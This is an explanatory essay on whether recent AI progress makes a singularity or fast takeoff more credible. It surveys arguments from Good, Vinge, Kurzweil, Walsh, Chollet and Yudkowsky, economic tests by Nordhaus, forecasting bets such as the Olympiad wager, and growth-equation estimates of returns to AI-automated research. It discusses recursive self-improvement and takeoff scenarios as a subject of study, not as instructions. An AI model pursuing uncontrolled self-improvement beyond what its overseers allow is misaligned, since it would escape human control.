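# Has recent AI progress made the singularity more credible? How people revise their views on a fast takeoff

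## What do "singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "fast takeoff" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes too fast and too large for people to foresee or control. The usual reason for expecting one is that AI research is itself intellectual work. If AI systems could do that work as well as people, they could build better AI systems, which could build still better ones. AI might then go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in years, months or less. For decades the idea was mostly a subject for science fiction, futurism and internet forums. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, thought academics had neglected it, perhaps because it sounded so speculative. Interest has spread much more widely since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

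The word "singularity" has several meanings, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another. So whether AI progress since then makes the singularity more credible depends on which meaning a person has in mind.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to use the word this way. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation about ever faster technological change, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann was talking about technology in general. It was the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, who put self-improving machines at the centre. His argument has four steps:

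1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good added that such a machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The loop is now called recursive self-improvement.

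Chalmers explains why the machine should be able to design something better than itself, and not merely something better than people could design. People designed the first such machine, so a designer that can beat the best human design can also beat that machine. This doesn't settle how large or fast the improvements would be. If the first new generation gains 10 points of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, the machines keep getting better forever but never gain more than 20 points in all. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which was too strong, because it also depends on the gains holding up as the research gets harder.

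He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century was out. Nobody did.

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge did the most to popularize the term "singularity", with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He had first used it in print in a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, according to his own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential feature of the singularity and allowed four routes to it: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He quoted Good with approval and expected runaway growth in intelligence. His distinctive claim is that once minds greater than ours are driving events, "our models must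 be discarded" and we can reason about the future only by analogy, for example with the rise of humans among the other animals.

Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising similar advances for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range of dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He based this range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

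Hardware matters even more to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that technology grows exponentially because each generation of tools helps to make the next. He thinks people underestimate this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so a century of progress at the 2001 pace would take only 25 years. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he set the date of the singularity at 2045.

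*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, lays out the simple calculation behind that date. Kurzweil projects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, a billion times as much, so each year's new hardware will perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶, and each year's new hardware will exceed the capacity of all human brains by a factor of a billion. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the singularity should come at that point rather than when new hardware first matches human brains, a decade or so earlier. The group also points out that Kurzweil expects software to advance quickly but gives no timeline for it, so nothing shows that it will be ready when the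 hardware is.

That calculation gives 2045 without assuming that machines improve themselves, although Kurzweil does believe that machine intelligence will redesign itself in ever faster cycles. MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports that he repeated the date in an October 2025 lecture. He described the singularity there as the point at which people have fully merged with AI and their intelligence expands a millionfold.

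In a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing these ideas into "Singularity paste". He separated three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). The three support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, a forecast that extends today's computing trends smoothly to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge, who held that nobody can forecast beyond that point, and Good, who expected the trend to steepen once machines do the designing.

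Kurzweil and Good conflict on the mathematics of growth. In plain exponential growth, the doubling time stays fixed. A quantity that doubles every year is enormous after thirty years but finite on every date, and Kurzweil says his curve contains no mathematical discontinuity. He thinks the growth rate is rising too, which makes the curve steeper but still finite. In an explosion, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Chalmers repeats an example from an early Yudkowsky essay, which Yudkowsky later marked obsolete. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers are now AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so speed would become infinite within four years.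 Physics rules out infinite speed, as Chalmers says, though machines could far exceed human ability before they hit a physical limit.

On a chart of AI progress, a measure that doubles at a steady pace, however quick, fits Kurzweil's picture. Good's picture requires the pace itself to increase because AI is doing the research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, but he also described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is much closer to Kurzweil's picture than to Good's.

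### Four claims that come apart

Someone who believes in "the singularity" today may believe any or all of the following:

1. AI will match human researchers soon.
2. AI research done by AI will then accelerate.
3. The acceleration will be large and short, with years of progress packed into months or less.
4. It will transform society at once.

An engineer might expect AI to match the best human researchers by 2030 but expect no acceleration, because AI research depends on experiments that need scarce chips, and new ideas may get harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Two measures help separate researchers' output from the pace of AI progress. Labour uplift is how many times more work researchers get done with AI than without it. AI-attributable acceleration is how many times faster AI as a whole is progressing because AI helps with the research. If programmers write code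 three times as fast but spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish, the uplift in coding is large but the acceleration is small.

One can also expect acceleration but doubt that it will be short. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, a forum retrospective on Yudkowsky's three schools, treats superintelligence as nearly inevitable but rejects a fast takeoff, arguing that conventional computers need a minimum amount of energy for each operation and nobody can expand the energy supply overnight. Commenters were unconvinced. One replied that the fundamental limits of computing are so far above present machines that we can infer almost nothing from them about how quickly AI could improve. That seems right, and chips, power stations and factories seem more likely to limit the speed.

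*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Others expect AI to improve rapidly before work in places such as hospitals and building sites changes much. One participant in a forum debate about takeoff thought that if AI arrived soon and improved through software alone, it could become far more capable than humans before the world economy grew at close to 25% a year.

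The claim about timing could be wrong even if the others are right. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it not unreasonable to suppose that the steps from there to greater-than-human AI and then to superintelligence would take only years.

The chance that all four claims are true depends heavily on the later ones. Suppose a person gives the first claim an 80% chance, the second 70% if the first is true, and the third and fourth 50% each if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 14%. If AI progress completely convinces this person of the first claim, that machines will soon match human researchers, the combined chance rises only to 17.5%, unless the same progress also changes their estimates for acceleration, takeoff or society.

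### How fast is a fast takeoff?

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A separate term, timelines, refers to forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive. A person who predicted in 2000 that AI would reach human level in 2028 and far surpass it in 2029 had long timelines and a short takeoff.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the discussion guide *Superintelligence 6*, his fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Much of the later debate uses the words differently. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for instance, defined slow takeoff by the growth of the world economy, so "slow" came to describe a smooth build-up with large effects along the way, however long it takes.

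This causes a good deal of confusion. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that newcomers take "slow" to mean "a long way off", although a smooth takeoff might well come sooner than a sudden one because AI would start contributing to AI development earlier. In the comments, one participant said that "slow" means more than ten years to some people and more than six months to others. Another compared Christiano's version to the industrial revolution at a hundred times the speed, which would fit 150 years of change into eighteen months, though someone else thought Christiano had five to ten years in mind. Even ten years is a short time for a government to adapt to machines that outthink it, and it counts as slow only in comparison with scenarios that play out over a weekend.

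Several participants wanted to replace adjectives like "fast" with a duration. A duration is even better with a defined start and end, such as two years from AI that matches the best researchers to AI that far surpasses them.

### Terms for measuring progress and revising beliefs

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes. A superforecaster is someone with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

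The likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change a belief. It is the probability of the observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, then takes a short form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the ratio of the chance that something is true to the chance that it is false, so a 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose a person gives a fast takeoff a 10% probability, then sees something three times as probable if a fast takeoff is coming as if it is not. Their odds should rise to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. If the observation were equally probable either way, the person should not change their estimate, however startling the news. Odds of zero stay at zero whatever the evidence. According to an article on Gizmodo, Good, who was a Bayesian, gave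 the existence of God a small positive probability so that evidence could in principle change his mind.

The year 2000 came without the ultraintelligent machine Good had forecast. This should have surprised people who thought such machines were close, so it was evidence against short timelines. It was almost no evidence against the intelligence explosion, because the loop could not have started without a first machine, whether or not Good was right about it.

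## What did believers and sceptics expect before late 2022?

Good was one of many people who wrongly predicted when thinking machines would arrive. By 2012 sceptics could point to about sixty years of such forecasts, which were the simplest reason to doubt the singularity. Other sceptics accepted that human-level AI would arrive but doubted that runaway improvement would follow. Believers disagreed about whether the change would start in one project or spread through the whole economy. All these views implied expectations, some of them vague, that people can now check.

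### Doubts about the dates

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a collection going back to the 1950s. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years away. If people say "twenty years" in every decade, we are about as likely to hear it when AI is far off as when it is near. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the forecast should hardly change anyone's mind.

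Armstrong and Sotala were wrong, though, to report that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their public spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. They had apparently used a column showing which predictions rested on "expert authority", roughly meaning expert judgement without further reasons. This counted Good and Kurzweil as experts in some rows and non-experts in others. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the mistake in a post with the same title. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them, 54% of those from researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% of those from other AI researchers. The groups are small, but predictions do seem to differ depending on who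 makes them.

AI Impacts cleaned up the collection and cut it to 65 predictions in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Of the predictions that gave a date by which human-level AI would probably exist, half gave 2037 or earlier, so many are still open. Forecasts made before and after 2000 put human-level AI about equally far in the future. This is only weak evidence for the story that it is "always twenty years away", because most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another. People who volunteered a forecast in public also tended to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people did in surveys, so some of the bad record may come from listening to people who had something exciting to announce.

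This is a good reason to discount confident dates, but not to think AI is far off, and it has no bearing on how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. The sceptics' pattern will hold if forecasters in the 2030s still put human-level AI about twenty years away, but not if their expected date has stayed the same or moved earlier.

By then, some believers had replaced dates with probabilities. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, estimated a chance of about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100 that AI would make world output grow by 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* treats these as high probabilities for an extraordinary claim.

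Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, offered a reason to expect AI to be late. In 2011 he and Mark Greaves wrote an article for *MIT Technology Review* against Kurzweil's date of 2045. AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, breaks the argument into premises:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. To get that software, we need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch.
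3. We are unlikely to understand the brain in enough detail by 2045.

In a passage that The Dish quoted in *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves wrote that neuroscientists find more variation the closer they look, so the brain gets harder to understand as knowledge of it grows. They called this obstacle the "complexity brake".

The first premise is sound, since faster hardware by itself only runs existing software faster. The third may well be true. The second is the weak one, because language models were built by something close to the route from scratch. Their developers choose a network's general design and a training procedure, and the network picks up its abilities from enormous amounts of text, without anyone first having to explain human cognition. So far, the success of language models counts against Allen's position, but it would regain support if models trained this way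 got stuck on abilities that people have and further progress had to wait for neuroscience.

### Doubts about self-improvement

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected machines to surpass people in 30 or 40 years, between about 2046 and 2056. But he doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially and quickly leave ours far behind. In a 2017 survey, half of the AI researchers who answered also thought the intelligence explosion argument was unlikely to be right. If AI matches people in 2030, Walsh will have been wrong about the date, but that would not weaken his case against the singularity.

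He first pointed out that exponential growth on one scale can be a straight line on another, so anyone who claims that machine intelligence is taking off has to say how they are measuring it. He then gave six arguments, which vary a good deal in strength.

Two of them are about limits. Physical laws will constrain any machine, and intelligence may have other limits that we don't know about. Some problems also grow faster than any plausible improvement in computers. Suppose a machine finds the shortest route through 20 towns by checking every possible order. Adding one town multiplies the number of orders by 21, so a machine twice as fast still couldn't handle 21 towns in the same time. These points are true, but Walsh concedes that AI mostly relies on shortcuts that work well enough in practice, and that we have no reason to think people are near the limit of intelligence. He adds that we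 have little reason to think the limit is far above us either. Even if a limit stopped an intelligence explosion, machines could still end up far more intelligent than people.

Another sceptical argument is that faster chips alone won't produce greater intelligence, just as a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. But in the usual scenario, the machine being sped up can already do AI research, so greater speed would let it do more. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) offers a different reply, suggesting that better mental representations could improve the quality of a machine's thought as well as its speed.

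Walsh also objected to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. It is one point on a spectrum that includes cockroaches and mice, and he saw no reason for runaway growth to start there. Believers reply that people, unlike mice, can design AI. Walsh thought this assumed the conclusion, because a mind that can build one improved machine may not be able to start an endless series of them. He is right that the first ability doesn't guarantee the second, but the believers' threshold is competence at AI research, which need not coincide with human intelligence in general.

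One of the arguments Walsh ranked strongest was that doing a task well is different from improving one's ability to learn. By 2016 deep learning had made computers much better at recognizing speech, but those speech systems hadn't improved deep learning. People had done that, slowly. This was a fair description of the technology at the time, and it refutes the idea that every gain in ability brings self-improvement. But the argument doesn't apply to a system whose task is machine learning research. It therefore gives a clear test of whether AI systems are finding better training methods or only performing better with the methods people gave them.

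The remaining objection is diminishing returns. Early improvements are often easy and later ones hard, so machines could keep improving forever and still not get far. Walsh used Allen's complexity brake to add that the problems may get harder faster than the machines get better. The philosopher David Thorstad later developed this objection at length. It is the hardest of the six to dismiss, because neither Good's reasoning nor Walsh's establishes whether returns will hold up. Settling that would require measuring how much research each further improvement takes.

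Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that he had made similar arguments a year before Walsh. After also considering the evidence on the other side, he leaned towards expecting a singularity. He and Walsh reached opposite conclusions despite listing much the same obstacles, which suggests that the arguments settled little without data.

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, went further in a 2017 essay and called an intelligence explosion impossible. His argument, as Yudkowsky quotes it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), has three main parts:

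- **Intelligence is specialized.** A mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem, shows that no method beats chance across all possible problems. A human brain is good at being human, much as an octopus's is good at being an octopus.
- **Surroundings matter more than brains.** People with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over the world, and a clever person raised in the jungle invents very little.
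- **The loop is already running.** Civilization has long used its tools to make better tools, yet science advances at a roughly steady pace, because bottlenecks appear wherever one part of a system speeds up.

The theorem does little to support Chollet's argument, because it averages over every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern, and the real world is full of patterns. After a coin has landed heads a thousand times, a mind that expects more heads will do better than one that treats every sequence as equally likely. Yudkowsky also has a good reply to the point about brilliant people. Humans all have much the same brain, so we can infer little from the differences among them about what a very different mind could do, just as studying the cleverest chimpanzee would not have shown that humans could build rockets.

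Yudkowsky's favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that taught itself Go from scratch in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. It is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Go has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once who won. Much AI research involves training expensive models and waiting to see whether an idea worked. Yudkowsky also argued that human minds combine inefficiently, citing a chess game in which Garry Kasparov alone beat thousands of people coordinating online. This example is stronger evidence against Chollet's view that only civilization as a whole could build superhuman AI.

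Neither man fully wins the argument about the pace of progress. Yudkowsky answered the claim that self-improving systems advance linearly by pointing to world output, which has grown exponentially. But steady exponential growth isn't an explosion in Good's sense. Yudkowsky also broadly agreed that science had advanced at a steady pace in recent decades. He blamed this on human bureaucracy, a problem he expected a single AI to avoid, but he didn't rule out that ideas were getting harder to find.

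Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster while their access to computers stayed limited, progress might speed up only fiftyfold. In the terms introduced earlier, that is a labour uplift of roughly 1,000 and an acceleration of 50. He therefore accepted that bottlenecks would remove 95% of the gain and still expected extraordinary progress. Chollet's view implies that the acceleration would be close to 1. It will gain support if AI systems take over most of the research and AI improves no faster than before. A sustained increase in the pace, beyond what extra money and chips can explain, will count against it.

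### Looking for a singularity in economic statistics

The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus asked what a singularity would look like in ordinary economic data. His paper came out in 2021, but drafts had circulated since 2015. In his model, the economy produces goods using labour and rapidly improving "information capital", such as computers and software. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can substitute information capital for labour.

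If the elasticity is below 1, labour remains a bottleneck. Computers become abundant, but their share of income shrinks and growth slows. If it is above 1, information capital gradually comes to dominate production. Because it also helps to produce more information capital, growth keeps accelerating. Nordhaus ran an example with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that becomes 10% more productive each year. Growth appears to change little for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

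He derived six tests from the model and applied them mostly to American data, defining a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows three of the tests, along with other indicators, and updates the results monthly.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Reading on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
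| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Left out: hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | No | Neutral |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes, but about 100 years to go | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | Left out: could go either way |
| Information capital becomes a rising share of all capital | Yes, but over 100 years to go | Mild to strong evidence |
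| Official figures miss a growing amount of productivity | No | Left out: no regular data yet |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford researchers saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation in July 2026 either. They rated six of their twelve indicators neutral, four mild and two strong. Because they compare recent figures with a trend held flat from 2010, an indicator can count as strong evidence even if it has only kept rising as it did before, as capital's share of income has. Haver Analytics, which excludes taxes on production and imports from its calculation, found that the large fall in labour's share that many people expect from AI had not happened by early 2026.

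Productivity is the most disputed of the three. Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the recent rise is more like the one after the 2009 financial crisis, when firms cut labour faster than output fell, than the 1990s boom, when output sped up. Even if Brynjolfsson is right, one year at 2.7% is far below Nordhaus's threshold. Investment looks more like the early stage of the process Nordhaus described. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that.

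These tests work well against Kurzweil's version of the singularity, in which smooth technological progress gradually transforms everything, because the early stages should already be visible. They are much weaker against Good's version. If AI improves itself inside a few companies before it does much work elsewhere, the national accounts could look ordinary until very late. Extrapolating capital's share for a century also assumes there will be no sudden change, which is what the tests are supposed to detect. In the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant accepted slow productivity growth as real evidence against a singularity soon, and thought economic history alone would put the chance by 2100 below 50%. But the same participant objected that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model with very strong assumptions.

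Runaway growth may not require passing the elasticity test. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which output becomes infinite in finite time without Nordhaus's assumption that capital easily replaces labour across the economy. Machines learn individual tasks from accumulating data and eventually become productive enough to replace people in those tasks. This is a mathematical result, and real economies don't reach infinite output, but it means that a low elasticity today wouldn't rule out runaway growth later.

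### One project or the whole economy?

Nordhaus looked for a change across the whole economy. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong place to look, and in 2008 he debated the question at length with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

Yudkowsky expected one project to build an AI that could improve its own design, and the improvements to compound inside that project before anyone else could catch up. He thought the system might go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in weeks or less. His main precedent was human evolution, where fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that could walk on the Moon.

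Hanson thought ability was made of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge from many sources. Firms copy, buy and trade improvements, so no project can get far ahead by relying only on its own. He also took very fast growth seriously. Ten years earlier, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he had found it possible in principle. He found it hard to see how any single new technology could cause it, but thought the accumulation of all new technologies over a century and a half might.

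Yudkowsky and Hanson therefore disagreed about how much of an advantage a single insight gives a project and how quickly that insight spreads to others. It would support Yudkowsky's view if one project pulled far ahead of all its rivals because of a discovery they couldn't copy, and Hanson's if rivals reached the same abilities at about the same time.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected a slow takeoff, defined it in measurable terms in 2018, as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has grown in recent decades, so even a slow takeoff would have no modern precedent. Christiano reasoned that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, and that people will use it as soon as it is useful. He therefore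 expected the world to have already changed greatly by the time superintelligence appears.

This definition made the dispute testable in principle, but the result would come very late. When Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on in 2021, Yudkowsky said that a four-year doubling before "the world ends" was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano was willing to bet, but he explained in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky could hardly win until the world was so close to ending that collecting the money would be unsatisfying.

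### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled for comparing forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading six-problem mathematics contest for school pupils. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later recorded as 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

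Usefully, Christiano wrote down in advance how he would react to a gold medal:

- He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.
- He would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a fast and sudden one, from 30% to perhaps 50%.

A maths contest doesn't involve machines improving themselves, but its result could still lead to the second change because Christiano expected abilities to arrive through the steady scaling of machine learning. Gold by 2025 would suggest that they could arrive early once somebody put serious engineering effort into a neglected area, and he took this as a sign that takeoff could be more abrupt.

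Moving from 30% to 50% changes the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, so he treated a gold medal as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Combined with his overall forecast of 8% for a gold medal, this implies that he gave one about a 13% chance if a hard takeoff was coming and about a 6% chance if not.

AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, the last eligible year. In 2024 AlphaProof, a specialized system from Google, solved four of the six problems, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. Shortly before the 2025 contest, the best general-purpose language models could solve only two of six problems on a similar American one. In July 2025, OpenAI announced gold-medal performance from an experimental general-purpose model. According to the company's description, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance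 on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google also reached the gold standard at that Olympiad. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

Yudkowsky won narrowly. He had thought the event twice as probable as Christiano did, which earned him one "bit" of credit under Christiano's scoring. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, if this were the only evidence and both had thought hard about their forecasts. Neither had, and Christiano withdrew the suggestion that anyone should shift their trust that much. One commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable.

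Both also thought the outcome unlikely. A 16% chance still means odds of more than five to one against. Another commenter had said 30%, and the prediction market stood at 58% before an early trader, who thought that too high, bet it down to 40%. The outcome is better evidence that both men underestimated AI in mathematics than that either understood takeoff. Christiano had said beforehand that the question had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in theorem proving. He had also said he would change his views by less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which fits the 2025 result, when the models solved five problems and missed the sixth.

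### Why language models encouraged both sides

The Olympiad result can be read as either gradual progress or a sudden jump. It looks gradual because AI took a year to go from silver standard to gold, but general-purpose models went from failing most of a similar contest to gold standard in only a few months. Two rival companies also reached gold together, which Hanson would have expected and which fits less well with the idea of one project racing ahead alone.

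Much the same is true of language models in general. People who expect a slow takeoff can point out that each generation improved on the last, and that customers found uses for the models long before they could replace human researchers. One participant in a forum debate put rough numbers on this. Suppose a believer in fast takeoff thinks general AI systems will be earning between $10 million and $10 trillion a year when the explosion begins, with each tenfold step equally likely. That range contains six steps, and passing $1 billion without an explosion rules out two of them. The believer had given this outcome a two-thirds chance, while a slow takeoff practically required it, so the odds should shift towards slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, with four steps ruled out, the factor would be 3.

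The other side never accepted those terms. An opponent in the same debate said that a fast takeoff would come from a kind of AI that didn't exist yet, so his belief implied nothing about the revenue of chatbots. He also thought it had been obvious for decades that ordinary AI could earn a billion dollars from translation alone. That second point is fair, so the early steps deserve less weight than they get in the calculation. The first is harder to defend as AI revenue grows. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also expect the world to be fairly normal when it starts, so they would be wrong if AI transformed the economy first.

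AI has become useful to programmers and mathematicians, but American output growth has so far stayed around its historical average, according to the Stanford lab's figures. People who expect a fast takeoff find support in this, because the more capable AI becomes without speeding up the economy, the less time remains for the slow build-up that Christiano described.

The two sides are looking at different quantities, so both can be right. Models have improved gradually, which supports the view that abilities don't appear from nowhere, while world output hasn't risen to match, which supports the view that any economic change will be abrupt. If world output doubles in the single year 2031, the takeoff would count as slow only if output had already doubled over an earlier four-year period. That period could start no later than January 2027, and growth would have to average about 19% a year over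 those four years.

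## Under what conditions would self-improving AI keep accelerating?

When AI does AI research, better AI gets more research done, but each discovery leaves harder ideas to find. Good left this growing difficulty out of his argument, and Walsh had no measurement of it. Economists put both effects into a single equation, and much of the serious debate about an intelligence explosion is now about which numbers to use in it.

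### The growth equation

The equation adapts a 1995 model of technological progress by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(−β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A is software efficiency, or how much useful AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and L is research effort. "Software" here covers algorithms, training methods, data and everything else except the chips.

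The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the pace of progress, because they often duplicate one another's work. At λ = 0.6, doubling their number speeds progress up by 52%. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency slows progress by 29% if effort stays the same.

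While people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. Once AI does it, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. L then grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

So growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. This is usually expressed as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

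Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. A modest difference in λ then decides the outcome:

| | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 93% as long | 107% as long |
| Tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| All ten doublings | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |

The left-hand column describes an explosion in the mathematical sense, because efficiency would become infinite after about 15 years. The equation must therefore stop working before then. But the explosion would be slow, with the pace of progress only doubling over the first seven and a half years. Progress accelerates more sharply the further λ exceeds β. If β were 0.2 and λ still 0.6, each doubling of efficiency would take only 76% as long as the last.

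The speed also depends on how much research effort AI supplies when it takes over from the human staff. If it supplies a hundred times as much as they did, then at λ = 0.6 progress immediately becomes about 16 times faster, and the ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times more efficient, take less than six months. At λ = 0.4, progress becomes about six times faster, and the doublings take a little over two years, even though each one takes longer than the last. A person can therefore believe that r is below 1 and that there will be no explosion in the strict sense, and still expect a very fast takeoff.

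Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. This might lead to what they call a software intelligence explosion, because better software would drive it without new chips.

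### Estimating r from past progress

No AI system has yet done all the research behind its successor, so estimates of r are based on research done by people. When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles twice in the time that effort doubles once, r is 2.

Eth and Davidson applied this method to several areas of machine learning and computer science. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI found that the best programs of 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computing power that 2012 programs had needed for the same results, so efficiency had doubled about every 15 months. Eth and Davidson compared rates like this with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster.

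*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a new estimate alongside the published ones, including those from Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025).

| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None | 1–4 |
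| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five central values are above 1, and the highest is for language models, the most relevant technology. But most of the ranges include values below 1, at which self-improvement would slow down. The estimates make an intelligence explosion plausible but far from established.

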